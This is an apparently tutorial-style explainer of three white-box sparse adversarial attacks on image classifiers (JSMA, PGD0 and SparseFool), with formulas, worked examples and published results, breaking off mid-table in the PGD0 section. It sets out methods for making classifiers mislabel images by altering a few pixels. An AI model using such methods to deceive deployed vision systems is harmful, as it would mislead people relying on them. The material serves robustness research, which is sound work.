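# JSMA, PGD0 and SparseFool: white-box attacks that change only a few pixels of an image

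## What it means to attack an image by changing a few pixels

JSMA, PGD0 and SparseFool are algorithms that make a classifier mislabel an image by changing a small number of its pixels. They limit how many pixels change but not how much each one changes, so a mid-grey pixel may turn pure black or pure white. JSMA, the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack, dates from 2016, and the other two followed within about three years. Researchers use such attacks mainly to measure robustness. If an algorithm can change a classifier's answer by altering four pixels, the classifier is not robust to four-pixel changes, however accurate it is on ordinary photographs. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019), which introduced PGD0, gives failed pixels, stickers and dirt on a windshield as real-world counterparts. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) gives the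 example of raindrops reflecting sunlight on a stop sign.

### The classifier and the attacker

A classifier receives an image as a list x of numbers between 0 and 1, with one number per pixel for a grey image and three (red, green, blue) for a colour image. The network computes a score for each class from x. These scores are called logits, written f(x), and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10.

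The cross-entropy loss L measures how badly the classifier does on an image whose correct class is c. It equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to c. If the first class is correct in the example, the loss is 0.42. Suppose an attacker alters the image and the logits become 1.2, 1.5 and 0.1. The classifier then picks the second class, the probability of the correct class drops to 0.37, and the loss rises to 0.99.

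Training adjusts the network's weights to lower this loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. To choose the changes, the attacker uses the gradient with respect to the input, which contains one derivative for every number in the image. If the derivative of the loss for some pixel is 3, raising that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.03. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the derivatives of the loss in one backward pass. The estimated change in loss is accurate only for small changes to the image, and moving a pixel from 0.1 to 1 is a large change. Attacks that change few pixels depend on such changes, which is one reason all three algorithms recompute their gradients as they go.

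Computing these gradients requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the architecture and can read the weights. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) also separate attacks by aim in their survey *Adversarial Examples*. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong class, while an untargeted attack may produce any wrong class. Untargeted attacks are easier because every targeted success is also an untargeted success. In both cases, the altered image that causes the error is called an adversarial example. The number of pixels changed in a targeted attack depends heavily on how the target is chosen. Carlini and Wagner (2016) therefore report separate results in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* for a random target, the easiest target for each image, and the hardest.

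### Counting the changes

The l0 count of an alteration is the number of entries that differ between the original image x and the altered image x′. For a grey image there is nothing more to say, because entries and pixels coincide. For colour images there are two counts. Croce and Hein count pixels, and a pixel adds 1 if any of its three colour values differs:

‖x′ − x‖₀ = number of pixels i for which x′ᵢⱼ ≠ xᵢⱼ in at least one colour j

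The alternative is to count each colour value separately. A pixel that goes from (0.2, 0.5, 0.7) to (1, 0.5, 0) counts as one changed pixel but two changed colour values. It would count as three colour values if the green value had changed too. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels, so each has 1,024 pixels but 3,072 colour values. Changing "2%" of an image therefore means changing about 20 pixels or about 61 colour values, depending on the unit. A result of 30 changed colour values could mean anywhere from 10 to 30 changed pixels.

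Papers differ on whether they count pixels or colour channels. Carlini and Wagner count pixels for their own attack, but they note that JSMA counts each colour channel separately, and they use both conventions when they compare the two attacks. The mismatch still causes problems. In *FocusBranch* (2026), Deng, He and colleagues used a strong attack called σ-zero to screen grey images before trying to prove them robust. They could not use it on CIFAR-10, because σ-zero counts colour values and their proofs concern pixels.

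Most work on adversarial examples uses other measures of the size of a change. The l1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels, the l2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, and the l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel. The table compares two alterations of a grey image with 784 pixels, the format of the handwritten digits in the MNIST test set.

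| Measure | Two pixels change, by +0.8 and −0.6 | All 784 pixels change, each by 1/28 |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | 2 | 784 |
| l1 | 1.4 | 28 |
| l2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| l-infinity | 0.8 | 0.036 |

The two alterations have the same Euclidean length but differ in almost every other way. A ball of radius r around an image is the set of all images within distance r of it. The l2 ball of radius 1 contains both altered images. The l-infinity ball of radius 0.05 contains only the one with a faint change to every pixel, and the l0 ball of radius 2 contains only the one with two conspicuous dots. A model that is robust inside one ball may therefore not be robust inside another.

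### Two problems and how to score them

There are two natural ways to pose the attack. The first asks for the smallest change that causes an error:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₀ over x′, subject to argmax f(x′) ≠ c and 0 ≤ x′ ≤ 1

Here argmax f(x′) is the class with the highest logit, and the last condition applies to every value in the image. An algorithm for this problem is a minimum-norm attack. For a targeted version, the condition becomes argmax f(x′) = t, where t is the chosen class. The second formulation fixes a maximum number of pixels k in advance and asks for the most damage within it:

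maximise L(c, f(x′)) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖₀ ≤ k and 0 ≤ x′ ≤ 1

This is a fixed-budget attack. It uses the loss as an imperfect substitute for the error itself. If the correct class has probability 0.40 and two others have 0.30 each, the image is still classified correctly, with a loss of 0.92. If the correct class has 0.48 and another has 0.52, the image is misclassified even though the loss is lower, at 0.73.

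SparseFool addresses the first problem and PGD0 the second. JSMA combines elements of both, changing more pixels until the network predicts the target class or the number of changed pixels reaches a preset limit.

The two problems produce different kinds of result. A minimum-norm attack gives a pixel count for each image, and these counts are usually summarised by their median. If the attack finds errors on five correctly classified images at 2, 3, 5, 9 and 40 pixels, the median is 5. The mean is 11.8, mostly because of the image that needed 40. A fixed-budget attack either causes an error within k pixels or fails, so its natural scores are the success rate and the robust accuracy. The success rate, which some papers call the fooling rate, is the share of attacked images on which the attack causes the intended error. The robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies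 correctly after the attack. On the same five images, an equally good fixed-budget attack would leave a robust accuracy of 40% at k = 5 and 20% at k = 10.

A single run of a minimum-norm attack gives the robust accuracy at every budget k, because one can count the images that needed more than k changed pixels. PGD0 needs a new run for each k, as Croce and Hein acknowledge. In *AttackBench*, a benchmark of more than a hundred attack implementations, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) plot robust accuracy across budgets for both kinds of attack. They object that the median perturbation size and the success rate at one budget cannot be compared directly, and that neither shows whether an attack still fails at larger budgets. A curve that stays flat at large budgets often indicates a fault in the attack.

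Medians and success rates can both mislead. A median usually covers only successful attacks, so if the attack in the example had failed on the 40-pixel image, its median would have improved from 5 to 4. Success rates depend on which images are counted. Croce and Hein count only the images that the model originally classified correctly, whereas Cinà and colleagues count the whole test set and treat an image that the model already gets wrong as a success at zero pixels. Robust accuracy equals one minus the success rate only under the second convention. Under the first, a model with 90% accuracy and a 50% success rate against it has a robust accuracy of 45%.

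Whatever the convention, robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true figure. Every error the attack finds is real, but a better attack might succeed on images where this one failed, which would lower the measured accuracy. Carlini and Wagner contrast this with proving mathematically that no permitted change works, which gives a lower bound and is much harder to do.

Fixed-budget attacks are also used in adversarial training. At each training step, the trainer attacks the current model by changing a batch of images to maximise the loss, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. The attack has to run at every step, so it must be fast, and it must stay within one fixed set of permitted changes. For these reasons, Croce and Hein adapted projected gradient descent, the standard method for l-infinity training, to the l0 ball.

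### The box constraint

Both formulas contain the condition 0 ≤ x′ ≤ 1, known in optimisation as a box constraint. It hardly matters for an attack that changes every pixel slightly. Suppose the attack must lower the lead of the correct class by 2.0 and spreads the change over a thousand pixels with derivatives of size 0.5. Each pixel then changes by 0.004, about one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. In a typical photograph, few pixels lie that close to a limit, and setting those few back to 0 or 1 weakens the attack only a little.

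If a single pixel with a derivative of 4 has to produce the same effect, its value must rise by 0.5. A pixel's available range is the distance it can move in the helpful direction before it reaches the limit. For a pixel already at 0.9, that range is 0.1, so clipping it to 1 leaves an effect of 0.4, a fifth of the effect required.

To measure how much this matters, Modas and colleagues changed DeepFool, an existing l2 attack, to minimise the l1 distance without restricting pixels to valid colours. The modified attack fooled VGG-16, a network trained on the large ImageNet collection of photographs, on almost 100% of images. It changed 0.037% of the pixels on average, or about 19 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. When they clipped the results to valid colours, the fooling rate fell to 13%. Clipping at each iteration did no better.

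### Why the l0 problem is hard

Gradient methods can't minimize the l0 count directly because its derivative is zero wherever it exists. If a changed pixel moves from 0.3 above its original value to 0.2 above it, the count stays the same. The count drops by one only when the difference reaches exactly zero. The derivative therefore gives no information about which pixel to restore.

The l0 ball is also not convex, so the guarantees of convex optimisation do not apply to it. For example, if two images each differ from the original in one pixel, but not the same pixel, both lie in the ball of radius 1. The point halfway between them differs from the original in two pixels, so it lies outside the ball. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, describe the ball of radius k as a union of flat pieces, one for every set of k pixels.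 With three grey pixels and k = 2, the ball consists of three planes that cross at the original image.

They also worked out the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the pieces. For grey images, it is the intersection of the box and a stretched l1 ball. Each pixel's change is measured as a fraction of the distance to the limit it is moving towards, and these fractions add up to at most k. This gives a geometric reason for using l1 as a substitute for l0 and for keeping the box limits, because without them an l1 ball of radius 2 would let a single pixel change by twice as much as it can. But the hull also contains images in which many pixels change slightly, so a small l1 distance doesn't guarantee that only a few pixels have changed.

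One could instead try every set of pixels. The number of 10-pixel sets in a CIFAR-10 image is

(1,024 × 1,023 × … × 1,015) / 10! ≈ 3.3 × 10²³

At a billion sets per second, the search would take about ten million years, and testing each set requires optimising 30 colour values. Deng and colleagues put the number of five-pixel sets in an MNIST image at about 2.4 × 10¹², and *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) describes a set-by-set proof as infeasible for more than two pixels. Recent verifiers can handle somewhat more pixels by grouping the sets. Deng and colleagues tried to prove robustness to changes of up to three pixels on ten CIFAR-10 images. After setting aside one misclassified image and four with known attacks, they succeeded for four of the remaining five, taking about five minutes for each.

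These difficulties don't arise for a linear classifier. Each pixel's effect is its weight times its available range, regardless of the other pixels, so the best choice is the k pixels with the largest products. Suppose three pixels have weights 3, 2 and 1 and available ranges 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. Their effects are 0.3, 1.6 and 0.9. The first pixel has the largest weight but the smallest effect, so for k = 2 the attacker should change the second and third.

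In a neural network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others. Consider a ReLU, a common building block, that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), with both pixels at 0. Raising either pixel to 1 leaves the output at 0, so both look useless to any method that ranks pixels one at a time. Raising both gives an output of 1. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) use units like this to build logic circuits out of ReLU networks. They prove that, for inputs made of 0s and 1s, deciding whether at most k changes can flip a network's answer is NP-complete, while for a linear classifier it takes only polynomial time. NP-complete means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but no known method finds one in reasonable time in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. If they are right, no fast algorithm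 can find the smallest set of changes for every network and input, though a particular trained network may be easier.

The three attacks give up that guarantee in different ways. JSMA is a greedy method that ranks pixels by the derivatives of the class scores, changes the highest-ranked ones, and repeats. PGD0 takes a gradient step on all pixels at once and then projects, replacing the result with the closest valid image that differs from the original in at most k pixels. SparseFool replaces the l0 count with the l1 distance and treats the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes, as flat near the image.

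## JSMA: choosing pixels from the derivatives of the class scores

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) introduced JSMA in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. It is a targeted attack, in which the attacker chooses a wrong class t for the model to predict. At each step, the algorithm computes the derivatives of the class scores with respect to every pixel, uses them to rank pairs of pixels, and turns the best pair fully white.

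### The Jacobian

The gradient of the loss gives one number per pixel, and that number mixes the effects on all the classes. JSMA keeps the classes apart. It uses the Jacobian, a matrix with one entry for every combination of class j and input value i:

Jⱼᵢ = ∂fⱼ(x) / ∂xᵢ

MNIST has 10 classes and 784 pixels per image, so the Jacobian has 7,840 entries, each giving the rate at which one logit changes with one pixel.

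Papernot and colleagues illustrate the idea with a tiny network they trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs between 0 and 1. At (1, 0.37) its output is 0.11, and at (1, 0.43) it is 0.95. The derivative with respect to the second input is very large between those two points and close to zero wherever either input is near 0, so it shows where a small change in that input will change the output a lot.

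They compute the matrix layer by layer from the input towards the output, and call it the forward derivative. Backpropagation gives the same numbers. JSMA's ranking uses only the derivative of the target's logit and the sum of the derivatives of all the other logits, so it doesn't need the whole matrix. That sum equals the derivative of the sum of the other logits, so two backward passes per step are enough, however many classes there are.

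### The saliency map

For each pixel i, write αᵢ for the derivative of the target's logit and βᵢ for the summed derivatives of the others:

αᵢ = ∂fₜ/∂xᵢ  and  βᵢ = Σ ∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ over all classes j ≠ t

The adversarial saliency map gives each pixel a score for being raised:

Sᵢ = 0 if αᵢ < 0 or βᵢ > 0; otherwise Sᵢ = αᵢ × |βᵢ|

The first condition rejects a pixel if raising it would lower the target's logit, and the second rejects it if raising it would increase the sum of the other logits. Among the remaining pixels, the product favours those that both raise the target's logit and lower the sum of the others substantially. A pixel with α = 5 and β = −5 scores 25, while one with α = 9 and β = −1 scores only 9, although the gap between the target's logit and the sum of the others grows by the same amount in both cases.

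To choose pixels to lower instead of raise, the attack uses a map with the sign conditions reversed. This map excludes a pixel if α > 0 or β < 0, and otherwise gives it a score of |α| × β. For example, a pixel with α = −2 and β = 3 scores 6, because lowering it by 0.1 raises the target's logit by 0.2 and lowers the sum of the other logits by 0.3.

The map has two weaknesses. First, β sums the derivatives of all the other classes, although the target's score only has to exceed the highest of theirs. A pixel that raises the current class by 2 and lowers eight irrelevant classes by 1 each has β = −6, which counts strongly in its favor. Second, the score ignores how much further a pixel can change, so a steep derivative counts fully even for a nearly white pixel that can barely get brighter.

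### Why JSMA picks pairs

Very few single pixels pass both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues score pairs instead. They add the two pixels' α values together, and likewise their β values, then apply the conditions and the product to these sums. One pixel can then compensate when the other narrowly fails a condition. Pixels C and D in this table are their example, and A and B are ordinary pixels added for comparison.

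| Pixel | α | β | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −3 | 6 |
| B | 4 | −1 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 0.1 | 0 (β is positive) |
| D | −0.5 | −6 | 0 (α is negative) |

A search over single pixels would choose A and could never choose C or D. But together, C and D have α = 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 and β = 0.1 − 6 = −5.9, so their score is 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55. This is the highest score of any pair in the table, above B and D (24.5) and A and B (24). In larger groups, pixels could compensate for each other even more, but the number of combinations grows quickly with group size.

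### The loop

The full algorithm for raising pixels starts with a search set containing every pixel and repeats these steps:

1. Compute α and β for every pixel of the current image.
2. Find the pair in the search set with the highest score.
3. Add a fixed amount θ to both pixels. With θ = 1, both become 1, the maximum.
4. Remove from the search set any pixel that has reached 0 or 1.
5. Stop if the network now predicts t, if the search set is empty, or if the number of steps has reached its maximum.

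A distortion limit Υ, the percentage of pixels that the attacker may change, sets the maximum number of steps. For MNIST, the maximum is 784 × Υ / 200, rounded down, because each image has 784 pixels and each step changes two. A limit of 14.5% allows 56 steps, or 112 pixels.

As printed, the algorithm includes pixels that are already white in its initial search set, so it can use part of a step on a pixel that cannot get any brighter. Later versions leave these pixels out.

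### The MNIST experiment

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading handwritten digits. Their trained network had 99.41% accuracy on the MNIST test set. They first took one image of each digit and tried to make the network classify it as each of the nine other digits, with no limit on distortion. All 90 attempts succeeded.

For the main experiment they took 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets and again attacked every image towards all nine wrong classes, for a total of 270,000 attempts. They set θ to +1 and the limit to 14.5%, because higher limits barely raised the success rate. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of attempts. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784, and each attempt took less than a second. Success rates on the three sets differed by less than 0.2 percentage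 points, so it made little difference whether the network had seen an image in training.

The limit also has some meaning for human viewers, who can still read most digits altered that much but can easily see the changes. The researchers showed digits with different amounts of distortion to 184 people online. People named the right digit about 90% of the time when the distortion was at most 14.29%, or 112 pixels, and 71% of the time when it was higher. A separate group that saw unaltered images was right 95.3% of the time.

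Turning a digit into a 1 or a 7 took the most pixels and failed most often, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy targets. Raising pixel values can only add ink, which may be why the thinnest digits are the hardest to produce. Papernot and colleagues found that they could predict which combinations of source and target digit would be difficult without running the attack, by counting the zeros in the first saliency map.

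The map for lowering pixels did worse, succeeding in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts, with a mean distortion of 3.62% on the successes. The researchers suggest that removing ink also removes the information the network needs to recognise another digit. A simpler possible explanation is that most of an MNIST image is black, and black pixels cannot go any lower, so this version has far fewer useful pixels to choose from.

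The 97% success rate depends partly on which trained network is attacked, even when the architecture is the same. In *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020), Combey, Loison and colleagues ran JSMA with the same limit on two LeNet-5 networks they had trained. On the first, which had 99.49% test accuracy, JSMA succeeded in 87.34% of attempts and changed 44.63 pixels on average. On the second, which had 98.94% test accuracy, it succeeded in 96.7% of attempts, close to the original result.

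### Logits or softmax

The original attack differentiates the logits, which Papernot and colleagues call the last hidden layer. They argue that the softmax produces extreme derivatives, which make the saliency map less accurate. They report better results with the logits but give no figures.

Later papers disagree about who used which layer. Carlini and Wagner call the logit version JSMA-Z and the softmax version JSMA-F. They say JSMA's inventors confirmed to them that they had used the softmax version to attack networks trained with a defence called defensive distillation. The survey by Yuan and colleagues credits the switch to softmax to Carlini and Wagner. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, treat softmax as the original and credit Carlini and Wagner with the logit version. A result labelled "JSMA" may therefore come from either version.

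The choice changes which pixels the attack picks. Write pⱼ for the probability of class j. The derivative of the target's probability is

∂pₜ/∂xᵢ = pₜ × (∂fₜ/∂xᵢ − Σ pₖ ∂fₖ/∂xᵢ), summing over all classes k

With the softmax, each class counts in proportion to its probability, whereas the logit version gives every class except the target the same weight. Suppose the current class has a logit of 10, the target 8 and a third class −20, and raising some pixel changes these logits at rates of −1, +3 and +5. On the logits, β = −1 + 5 = 4, which is positive, so JSMA rejects the pixel. But the third class has a probability of about 10⁻¹³, so its rise is irrelevant. On the softmax, the target's probability rises at a rate of 0.42, and the pixel passes. Carlini and Wagner make the same criticism and are surprised that the logit version works at all.

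If the target's probability pₜ is 10⁻⁶, the factor pₜ in front makes all the derivatives a million times smaller. Because they all shrink by the same factor, the ranking of the pixels stays the same until the numbers become too small for the computer to represent.

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their derivatives add up to 0, and β is exactly −α. The two rejection conditions therefore become one, and the score of a pair is the square of its summed α. The best pair is always the two pixels with the highest α, which a program can find without comparing pairs.

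JSMA worked better with the softmax on MNIST, but measurements on CIFAR-10 conflict. The table gives the mean number of changes the attack needs when it has no distortion limit.

| Study and data | Target class | Logits | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, MNIST | easiest | 20 | 17 |
| Carlini and Wagner, MNIST | random | 56 | 45 |
| Carlini and Wagner, MNIST | hardest | 180 | 100 |
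| Carlini and Wagner, CIFAR-10 | easiest | 20 | 25 |
| Carlini and Wagner, CIFAR-10 | random | 58 | 110 |
| Carlini and Wagner, CIFAR-10 | hardest | 150 | 240 |
| Wiyatno and Xu, MNIST | easiest | 52.0 | 17.9 |
| Wiyatno and Xu, CIFAR-10 | easiest | 42.2 | 15.5 |

On MNIST, the two studies report similar results for the softmax version (17 and 17.9) but very different results for the logit version (20 and 52.0), even though both used the same architecture. Something other than the choice of layer, perhaps a difference in the code, must explain part of that gap. The softmax version probably needs fewer pixels on MNIST, but how many fewer is uncertain.

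Defensive distillation makes the softmax version fail almost every time. The defense trains a second network on the probabilities produced by a first one, dividing the logits by a constant during training but not afterwards. With a constant of 100, the logits end up roughly 100 times larger, so most probabilities round to exactly 0 or 1 and their derivatives round to 0. Against such networks, Wiyatno and Xu found that the softmax version succeeded 0.1% of the time on MNIST and 4.5% on CIFAR-10, while the logit version succeeded every time.

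That last result contradicts Carlini and Wagner, who report that both versions fail on distilled networks and argue that the larger logits magnify the influence of irrelevant classes. But multiplying every logit by 100 also multiplies every α and β by 100, so all scores grow by the same factor and no α or β changes sign. Larger logits alone therefore cannot change which pair the logit version picks, and if it failed on their networks, the failure must have had another cause.

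### The cost of comparing pairs

With n input values there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the logit version compares all of them at every step.

| Input | Values | Pairs per step |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28 grey | 784 | 306,936 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 colour | 3,072 | 4,717,056 |
| 224 × 224 colour | 150,528 | about 1.13 × 10¹⁰ |

A 224 × 224 photograph has 49 times as many colour values as a CIFAR-10 image, and so about 2,400 times as many pairs. At a billion pairs per second, each step would take around 11 seconds. An attack that changed 200 colour values would need 100 steps, which would take about 19 minutes for one image and one target.

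Carlini and Wagner met this problem on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that takes 299 × 299 colour images. They estimated that each step would need 2³⁶ operations, about 69 billion, and judged the attack impossible to run. They report that the success rate "falls off dramatically" when the attack searches single pixels instead of pairs, but they give no number. They therefore reported a 0% success rate for JSMA on ImageNet. This figure reflects the computation required and is not evidence that ImageNet classifiers resist the attack. They also gave the softmax version 0%, although ranking the pixels would have been enough to find its best pair.

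### Testing the design choices

JSMA fixes four things in advance: the target class, the direction in which pixels move, how far they move, and the rule that a changed pixel stays changed. Wiyatno and Xu varied the first three. Their non-targeted version has no target class and chooses pixels that lower the correct class's score. At each step, their Maximal JSMA considers every pair of pixels, every class and both directions, and takes the combination with the highest score. It stops as soon as the network assigns the image to any wrong class.

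They attacked every correctly classified test image in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. They used the softmax version with full-size changes and no distortion limit, and nearly every attack succeeded. For ordinary JSMA, they ran the attack on each image towards each of the nine wrong classes and kept the result that needed the fewest steps. The figures are the mean number of changed values, so on CIFAR-10 each colour channel of a pixel counts separately.

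| Attack | Direction | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA, easiest target | up | 16.9 | 17.0 | 15.0 |
| JSMA, easiest target | down | 18.5 | 31.1 | 16.6 |
| Non-targeted JSMA | up | 17.6 | 18.8 | 17.5 |
| Non-targeted JSMA | down | 19.7 | 33.2 | 19.6 |
| Maximal JSMA | both | 14.9 | 18.7 | 17.4 |

Maximal JSMA needs 12% fewer changes than ordinary upward JSMA on MNIST, but 10% more on Fashion-MNIST and 16% more on CIFAR-10. Wiyatno and Xu conclude that it combines the strengths of the other variants, but their results support this only on MNIST. The non-targeted upward version is a fairer baseline because it also needs just one run per image. Compared with that version, Maximal JSMA changes 2.7 fewer pixels on MNIST and only 0.1 fewer on each of the other two datasets. Maximal JSMA has more options at each step, but this doesn't guarantee a better result from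 a greedy method, because the steepest change at one step may not lead to the nearest misclassification.

Fixing the target class makes JSMA change more pixels than necessary when any misclassification would do. Carlini and Wagner found that the softmax version needed to change 17 pixels on MNIST for the easiest target and 45 for a random one. An attacker can avoid the extra changes by trying all nine targets, which takes nine times the computation, or avoid most of them with one non-targeted run.

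Direction matters mainly on Fashion-MNIST, where lowering pixels takes almost twice as many changes as raising them. On MNIST, with no distortion limit and the easiest target, lowering pixels always worked and needed only 1.6 more changes than raising them. The earlier 64.7% success rate came from attempts at all nine targets under a distortion limit, so we can infer little from it about how easily lowering pixels can cause some misclassification.

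Full-size changes work well if the aim is to change few pixels. Papernot and colleagues had already observed that a smaller θ increases the number of pixels changed. Wiyatno and Xu repeated their tests with steps of 0.1 and a cap of 0.5 on the total change to any value. The number of changes for upward JSMA rose from 16.9 to 41.6 on MNIST and from 15.0 to 23.6 on CIFAR-10, while the l2 distance from the original images fell from 3.26 to 1.95 on MNIST and from 2.24 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Because they changed the step and the cap together, we can't tell how much each contributed. Maximal JSMA did better in this setting, with 31.5 changes on MNIST, but it failed on 1.8% of the images there.

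None of these experiments tests the fourth choice. Papernot and colleagues describe the algorithm as a best-first search "without backtracking". With full-size steps, this is also true of Maximal JSMA, because each pixel leaves the search set as soon as it is changed. A pixel that looked useful at the first step may contribute nothing by the last. Because pixels are changed in pairs, the final step also changes two even when one would have been enough. An attacker could restore the changed pixels one by one and keep each restoration that preserves the misclassification. This would take one evaluation of the network per changed pixel, or about 32 for a typical MNIST success. Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack, which starts with all the pixels and discards the unhelpful ones, changes far fewer pixels than JSMA, but it also optimises the pixel values, so we can't attribute its advantage to the discarding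 alone.

Fixing the saliency map gives the clearest reductions in the pixel count. Combey and colleagues keep JSMA's loop and change only the score. Their Weighted JSMA multiplies the derivative of each of the other classes by that class's probability before adding them up. In the earlier three-class example, the third class now has almost no weight, so the weighted β is about 0.88 × (−1) = −0.88, and the pixel passes with a score of 3 × 0.88 = 2.64. Taylor JSMA also multiplies each pixel's derivatives by its available range, 1 − xᵢ, which lowers the scores of nearly white pixels with steep derivatives.

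They compared the three scores on both datasets by attacking the correctly classified test images towards every wrong class, changing at most 112 values per image.

| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST mean changes | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 mean changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.34% | 44.63 | 84.91% | 46.13 |
| Weighted JSMA | 96.98% | 38.10 | 94.99% | 38.82 |
| Taylor JSMA | 98.68% | 35.50 | 96.96% | 37.45 |

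Taylor JSMA changes about a fifth fewer values than JSMA on both datasets. The true gain is probably larger, because the means cover only successful attacks and Taylor JSMA succeeds on many difficult cases that JSMA's mean leaves out. Most of the improvement comes from the probability weights, and a smaller part comes from the available range. Combey and colleagues define all three attacks on the logits, but the softmax version of JSMA already weights classes by their probability, so switching JSMA from the logits to the softmax outputs might give some of the same gain.

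The weights also help Maximal JSMA. On the first 1,000 test images of GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes, they cut the mean number of changed values from 18.99 to 15.52 and raised the success rate from 98.44% to 99.37%.

A better score also makes a network appear less robust. Combey and colleagues added 20,000 images made with JSMA to the MNIST training set and trained a new network. JSMA succeeded against it in 77.94% of attempts, almost ten percentage points lower than against the original network. Taylor JSMA, with the same limit on the number of pixels, still succeeded in 85.08%.

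## PGD0: gradient steps cut back to k pixels

Croce and Hein adapted PGD0 from projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack for making faint changes to every pixel. At each iteration, PGD0 moves the whole image along the gradient of the loss, then restores all but k pixels to their original values. Because it chooses the k pixels again each time, it can undo a poor early choice, whereas JSMA never undoes a change.

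### PGD in the l-infinity ball

PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed set of allowed images. It alternates between a step that should raise the loss and a projection back onto that set. In *Mind the Box* (2021), a later paper on l1 attacks, Croce and Hein write this in a general form that covers every kind of ball:

x⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = P(x⁽ⁱ⁾ + η · s(∇L(x⁽ⁱ⁾)))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, s turns it into a direction, η is the step size and P is the projection. (The name says "descent" because raising L is the same as lowering −L.)

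In the l-infinity version, no value may move more than ε from the original, and s keeps only the sign of each derivative. If the loss is roughly linear, the attacker gains most by moving every value as far as the limit allows, whether its derivative is large or small. Each value can range from max(0, x − ε) to min(1, x + ε) independently of the others, so the projection just clips it to that interval.

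With ε = 0.03, η = 0.01 and three pixels at 0.50, 0.98 and 0.20 whose derivatives are 3, 0.2 and −1, one step gives 0.51, 0.99 and 0.19. If the derivatives keep their signs, the pixels reach 0.53, 1.00 and 0.17 after three steps and then stop changing. A real network's loss is not linear, so PGD usually starts from a random point in the ball, and researchers often run it several times in case one start leads to a poor maximum.

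### The PGD0 iteration

PGD0 keeps this structure but changes both the direction and the projection:

z⁽ⁱ⁾ = x⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + η · ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

x⁽ⁱ⁾ = Pₖ(z⁽ⁱ⁾)

The l1 norm ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives. Dividing the gradient by it makes the sizes of the changes to the colour values add up to η, with the largest changes where the derivatives are largest in absolute value. Pₖ is the projection onto valid images that differ from the original in at most k pixels.

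A sign step would work badly here because it would move every value of the original image by the same amount, leaving almost no differences for the projection to rank the pixels by.

The division also keeps the step from shrinking when the network is confident. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient is

∇L = Σ pⱼ (∇fⱼ − ∇f_c), summing over all wrong classes j

where pⱼ is the probability of class j. If the correct class has a probability of 0.999, the wrong classes share only 0.001, and the gradient is very small. Dividing by its norm restores the full step length. It can't help if rounding has turned the gradient into exact zeros, which is a risk with the defensively distilled networks that defeated the softmax version of JSMA.

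The same formula shows that PGD0 weights each wrong class by its probability, much as Weighted JSMA does. This form of the attack is untargeted. A targeted version can instead lower the loss for the chosen class.

### Deriving the projection

Let x be the original image and y the point that the gradient step has reached. The projection is the solution of

minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − zᵢⱼ)² over z, subject to 0 ≤ zᵢⱼ ≤ 1 and at most k pixels with zᵢ ≠ xᵢ

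with i running over pixels and j over colours. Suppose someone had already chosen the set M of pixels that may change. Every pixel outside M must return to xᵢ, at a cost of

Aᵢ = Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − xᵢⱼ)²

A pixel inside M can take any valid colour. The closest one comes from clipping each value, z*ᵢⱼ = max(0, min(1, yᵢⱼ)), and its cost is

Bᵢ = Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − z*ᵢⱼ)²

The total is therefore the sum of Aᵢ over all pixels, minus the sum over the pixels in M of φᵢ = Aᵢ − Bᵢ, which Croce and Hein call the gain. The first sum is the same for every M, and each φᵢ is at least 0 because the original colour is itself valid and clipping finds the closest valid colour. The total is therefore smallest when M consists of the k pixels with the largest gains. The projection clips those pixels and resets the rest to their original colours.

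The table shows one step on a grey image with k = 2. The derivatives are 4, 8, −2 and 5, so their l1 norm is 19, and with η = 1.9 the gradient step moves each pixel by a tenth of its derivative.

| Pixel | Original x | After the step y | Clipped z* | Cost of reset A | Cost of clipping B | Gain φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Q | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
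| R | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
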